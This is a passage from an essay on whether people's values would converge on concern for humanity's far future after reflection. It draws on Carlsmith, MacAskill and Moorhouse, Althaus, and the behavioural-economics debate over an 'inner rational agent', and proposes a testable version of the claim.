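The other improvements leave much more room for choice. Suppose Joan cares only about things that will be over by 2100. If she wishes she were a more loyal friend, becoming more like the person she wishes to be could narrow her concern. If people grow up further together, they will change one another, and those who already lean the same way may push each other further in that direction. The builders would have to decide how long the imagined process lasts, what people read, and whom they meet, and they could unintentionally influence the result through these choices.

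Joe Carlsmith made a general argument out of this problem in a 2021 essay, *On the Limits of Idealized Values*. He discusses the view that what a person ought to want is whatever an idealised version of her would want. Different ways of idealising her may produce versions who want different things, and nothing need make one of them the true authority. One version of Joan might spend a century reading alone, while another spends it raising children in twenty countries. If Joan picks the version whose conclusions she likes, she is relying on the values that the process was supposed to improve. She might also find that the wisest version has become too strange for her to want to obey. (Gloor's framework, in which people partly choose their life goals, raises a similar doubt.)

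Carlsmith doesn't conclude that people should stop trying to improve their values. Joan can still prefer some ways of thinking to others and look for conclusions that don't depend on which she chooses. If every process she respects would lead her to want humanity to outlast the century, her choice hardly matters. Nobody knows whether the same processes would agree on what she should want for the year 3000.

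### Why reflection might drive people apart

William MacAskill is one of the best-known longtermists, but he doesn't expect most people to end up sharing his values. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), he and Fin Moorhouse ask whether most people with power, given good conditions for reflection, would find the correct moral view and act on it. They were surprised by how many readers of earlier drafts thought that even a dictator probably would. They argue that such widespread convergence is unlikely.

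They argue, in part, that people agree today because they haven't thought for very long, and compare reflection to a walk. Two people who start at the same spot and walk ten metres will still be close together, whatever directions they choose. If their directions differ by ten degrees, they will be less than two metres apart after ten metres, but about 17 miles apart after 100 miles.

People may also agree now because some goods, such as health and wealth, are useful for almost any purpose. A person who values only pleasure and a person who values only getting what she wants will both pay for a new hospital. If technology let them redesign their lives completely, the first might choose endless bliss with no desires left to satisfy, and the second would see that as a disaster.

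Social pressure can produce agreement too. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe how the Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890, when its president announced a revelation after years of pressure from the US government. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Someone who saw only the change of opinion might mistake it for the result of moral argument.

The rest of their case depends on whether moral truths exist independently of what people want. If they don't, people have to answer many questions for themselves, such as which experiences are best and how to trade pleasure against other goods. They also have to decide how to reflect, including how much weight to give their first intuitions. MacAskill and Moorhouse see no reason why people with different starting points would answer all these questions the same way.

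If there are such truths, people might find them and still not act on them. A man might buy his partner a birthday present even if he suspects that, after years of ethical reflection, he would give the money to strangers instead. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that many people would defer to a wiser self they found alien, even if that self could explain its reasons. They compare giving such an explanation to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest.

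They also discuss the hope that people will become more altruistic once they are rich enough to satisfy their own wants. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at 5%, but they give away only about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. This is some evidence against that hope, and also against the idea that people neglect others mainly because they lack good options. However, the figure covers all kinds of giving and doesn't show what billionaires would do after reflection.

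The analogy with walking assumes that nothing pulls the walkers together. If they are in a valley and both prefer to go downhill, a longer walk will bring them closer. A shared human nature might bring people's values closer in the same way, since nearly everyone loves some other people and dislikes pain. MacAskill and Moorhouse also set a demanding standard, because they think people have to agree on fine details to reach a future close to the best possible. Habryka's claim needs much less agreement, since two people could disagree about everything that makes a civilisation good and still both want somebody to be alive in 2400.

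Persson and Savulescu reach a similar conclusion in *On the prospects of longtermism*, arguing that longtermism is unlikely to become a permanent worldwide ideal while people favour themselves and those close to them. They note that MacAskill says he took a long time to accept it, and infer that we shouldn't expect much from people with less moral motivation and less information. But others may accept it faster than a pioneer did, just as students now learn in a term mathematics that took its inventors decades.

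Some values might persist because the people who hold them refuse to reflect on them. The researcher David Althaus worries about fanatical ideologies that forbid questioning and treat doubters as enemies. A believer could ask a superintelligent adviser to spread their creed but never examine it. In a small pilot survey, Althaus found that 22% of religious participants at least tentatively agreed that if hell didn't exist, we should create it to punish sinners. Very long-term goals need not be kind, since someone could want that punishment to last forever.

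Fanatics may change their minds when they discover that their factual beliefs are false. Althaus allows for this, and he suggests that some people with cruel impulses would get rid of them if they could. Agreement with one shocking sentence in a pilot study is also weak evidence of what anyone would want after long thought. But we can't defend convergence by saying that a fanatic hasn't really reflected until he gives up his fanaticism, because that would define reflection by its result.

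### The inner rational agent

Economists have a similar dispute about everyday choices. Suppose diners in a cafeteria take cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the counter. Many behavioural economists would like to set aside such influences and help people get what they would choose if they reasoned properly. In 2016, Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden objected that this approach treats each person as a rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts them. Psychology gives us little reason to believe in this inner agent.

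They argue that the inner agent may have no settled preferences, not just that its preferences are hard to discover. A diner could have perfect information, unlimited attention and complete self-control, and still want cake more when it is in front of him. He has made no reasoning error that we could correct to find out whether he "really" prefers fruit. Similarly, someone may care about the year 3000 after watching a documentary and forget about it at a family dinner, without having a settled preference about it.

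The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that economists can correct people's errors without believing in an inner agent. A doctor who tells a patient that his pills are harmful doesn't need a theory of the patient's true self, and neither does the person who gives Fred the right box. This defence works well when the person would recognise the error himself, but less well when an adviser calls a short horizon an error and the person has no false belief.

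Taking people's present preferences at face value doesn't avoid the problem, because ignorance and framing shape those too. If a small change in question order can shift people's priorities between preventing extinction and meeting current needs, an official who wants to respect their priorities still has to decide which version of the question to use. Those priorities may also rest on a mistake. A voter who opposes a safety measure because she thinks it would cost her £1,000, when it would cost £10, might support it once she learned the price.

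The cafeteria example is therefore a problem both for longtermists who assume that people's ordinary choices hide a concern for the distant future and for sceptics who assume that those choices reveal a settled lack of concern. Some people may have no definite view until they think about the question, and whether they then become long-term planners or devoted grandparents might depend on what they think about first.

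### Errors in both directions

A longtermist can overstate other people's concern for the far future by counting every sign of it and explaining away evidence against it. She takes a politician at his word when he praises future generations, but blames the electoral cycle when he cuts the research budget. When a survey shows that people put the living first, she says they haven't thought about it. Each explanation may be correct, but if she would explain away any contrary evidence like this, the evidence doesn't support her belief.

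A sceptic can make the opposite mistake with the same evidence. He takes the budget cut as proof of what the politician values and dismisses the speech as insincere. When people change their answers after a reminder about the long run, he says the researchers manipulated them. He may also mistake caution for indifference. If a woman won't fund a seed vault because she expects it to flood, he could conclude that she doesn't care whether anyone in 2300 has seeds.

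We can't tell from the averages which mistake is more common. Americans seem to underestimate one another's concern for future generations, which might suggest that scepticism is the usual error, but the false consensus effect could also be present in the same population. Suppose people who care a great deal guess that the average American's concern extends 24 generations ahead, people who care little guess 18, and the correct figure is 28. Both groups have guessed too low, even though each group's guess leans towards its own view.

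Barnett and Habryka each think the public holds values that fit their own wider positions. Barnett wants to speed up AI development for the sake of people alive today, and he thinks people care mostly about the living. Habryka considers it a grave mistake to accept high risks of extinction for faster progress, and he thinks people care strongly about humanity's future. We would expect this match if both were projecting, but also if each had based his policy views partly on what he saw people want. The match is a reason to ask for better evidence, but it doesn't show that either is wrong.

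### What a careful claim has to specify

The claim that people would care about humanity's future on reflection is too vague to test. A more careful version would be a prediction about the result of an experiment like the one proposed earlier. One such prediction might be that if British adults spent twenty hours studying the best arguments on both sides, at least half would choose, two years later, to give up 1% of a year's income to reduce the risk of extinction after 2150.

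This version specifies that the values are those of British adults. They include people in Ben's village and at Ada's charity, so a poll of either place alone couldn't confirm it. It also specifies the process, the price and the dates, but it would need to specify the order of the readings too if that affected the result.

Researchers could separate participants' values from their doubts about what works by asking what they would pay for a measure certain to succeed. They could also ask how else participants would like to spend the money, because someone who prefers the extinction fund to a holiday may still prefer a children's hospital to both.

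Even a correct prediction of what someone would value after reflection wouldn't settle whether anyone may act on it today. If a man learns that twenty hours of reading would change his priorities, he might welcome the change, or he might see it as he sees the effects of a skilled salesman. Before an official spends his taxes on what he would come to want, she needs to find out whether he accepts such reading as a good way to decide, or justify the spending on grounds that don't depend on his consent.

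A sceptic's claim needs the same detail. "People mostly care about the living" could mean that fewer than one in ten adults would make that sacrifice after the same twenty hours, or only that most wouldn't make it now. Low birth rates and household budgets are some evidence for the second claim, but very little evidence for or against the first.
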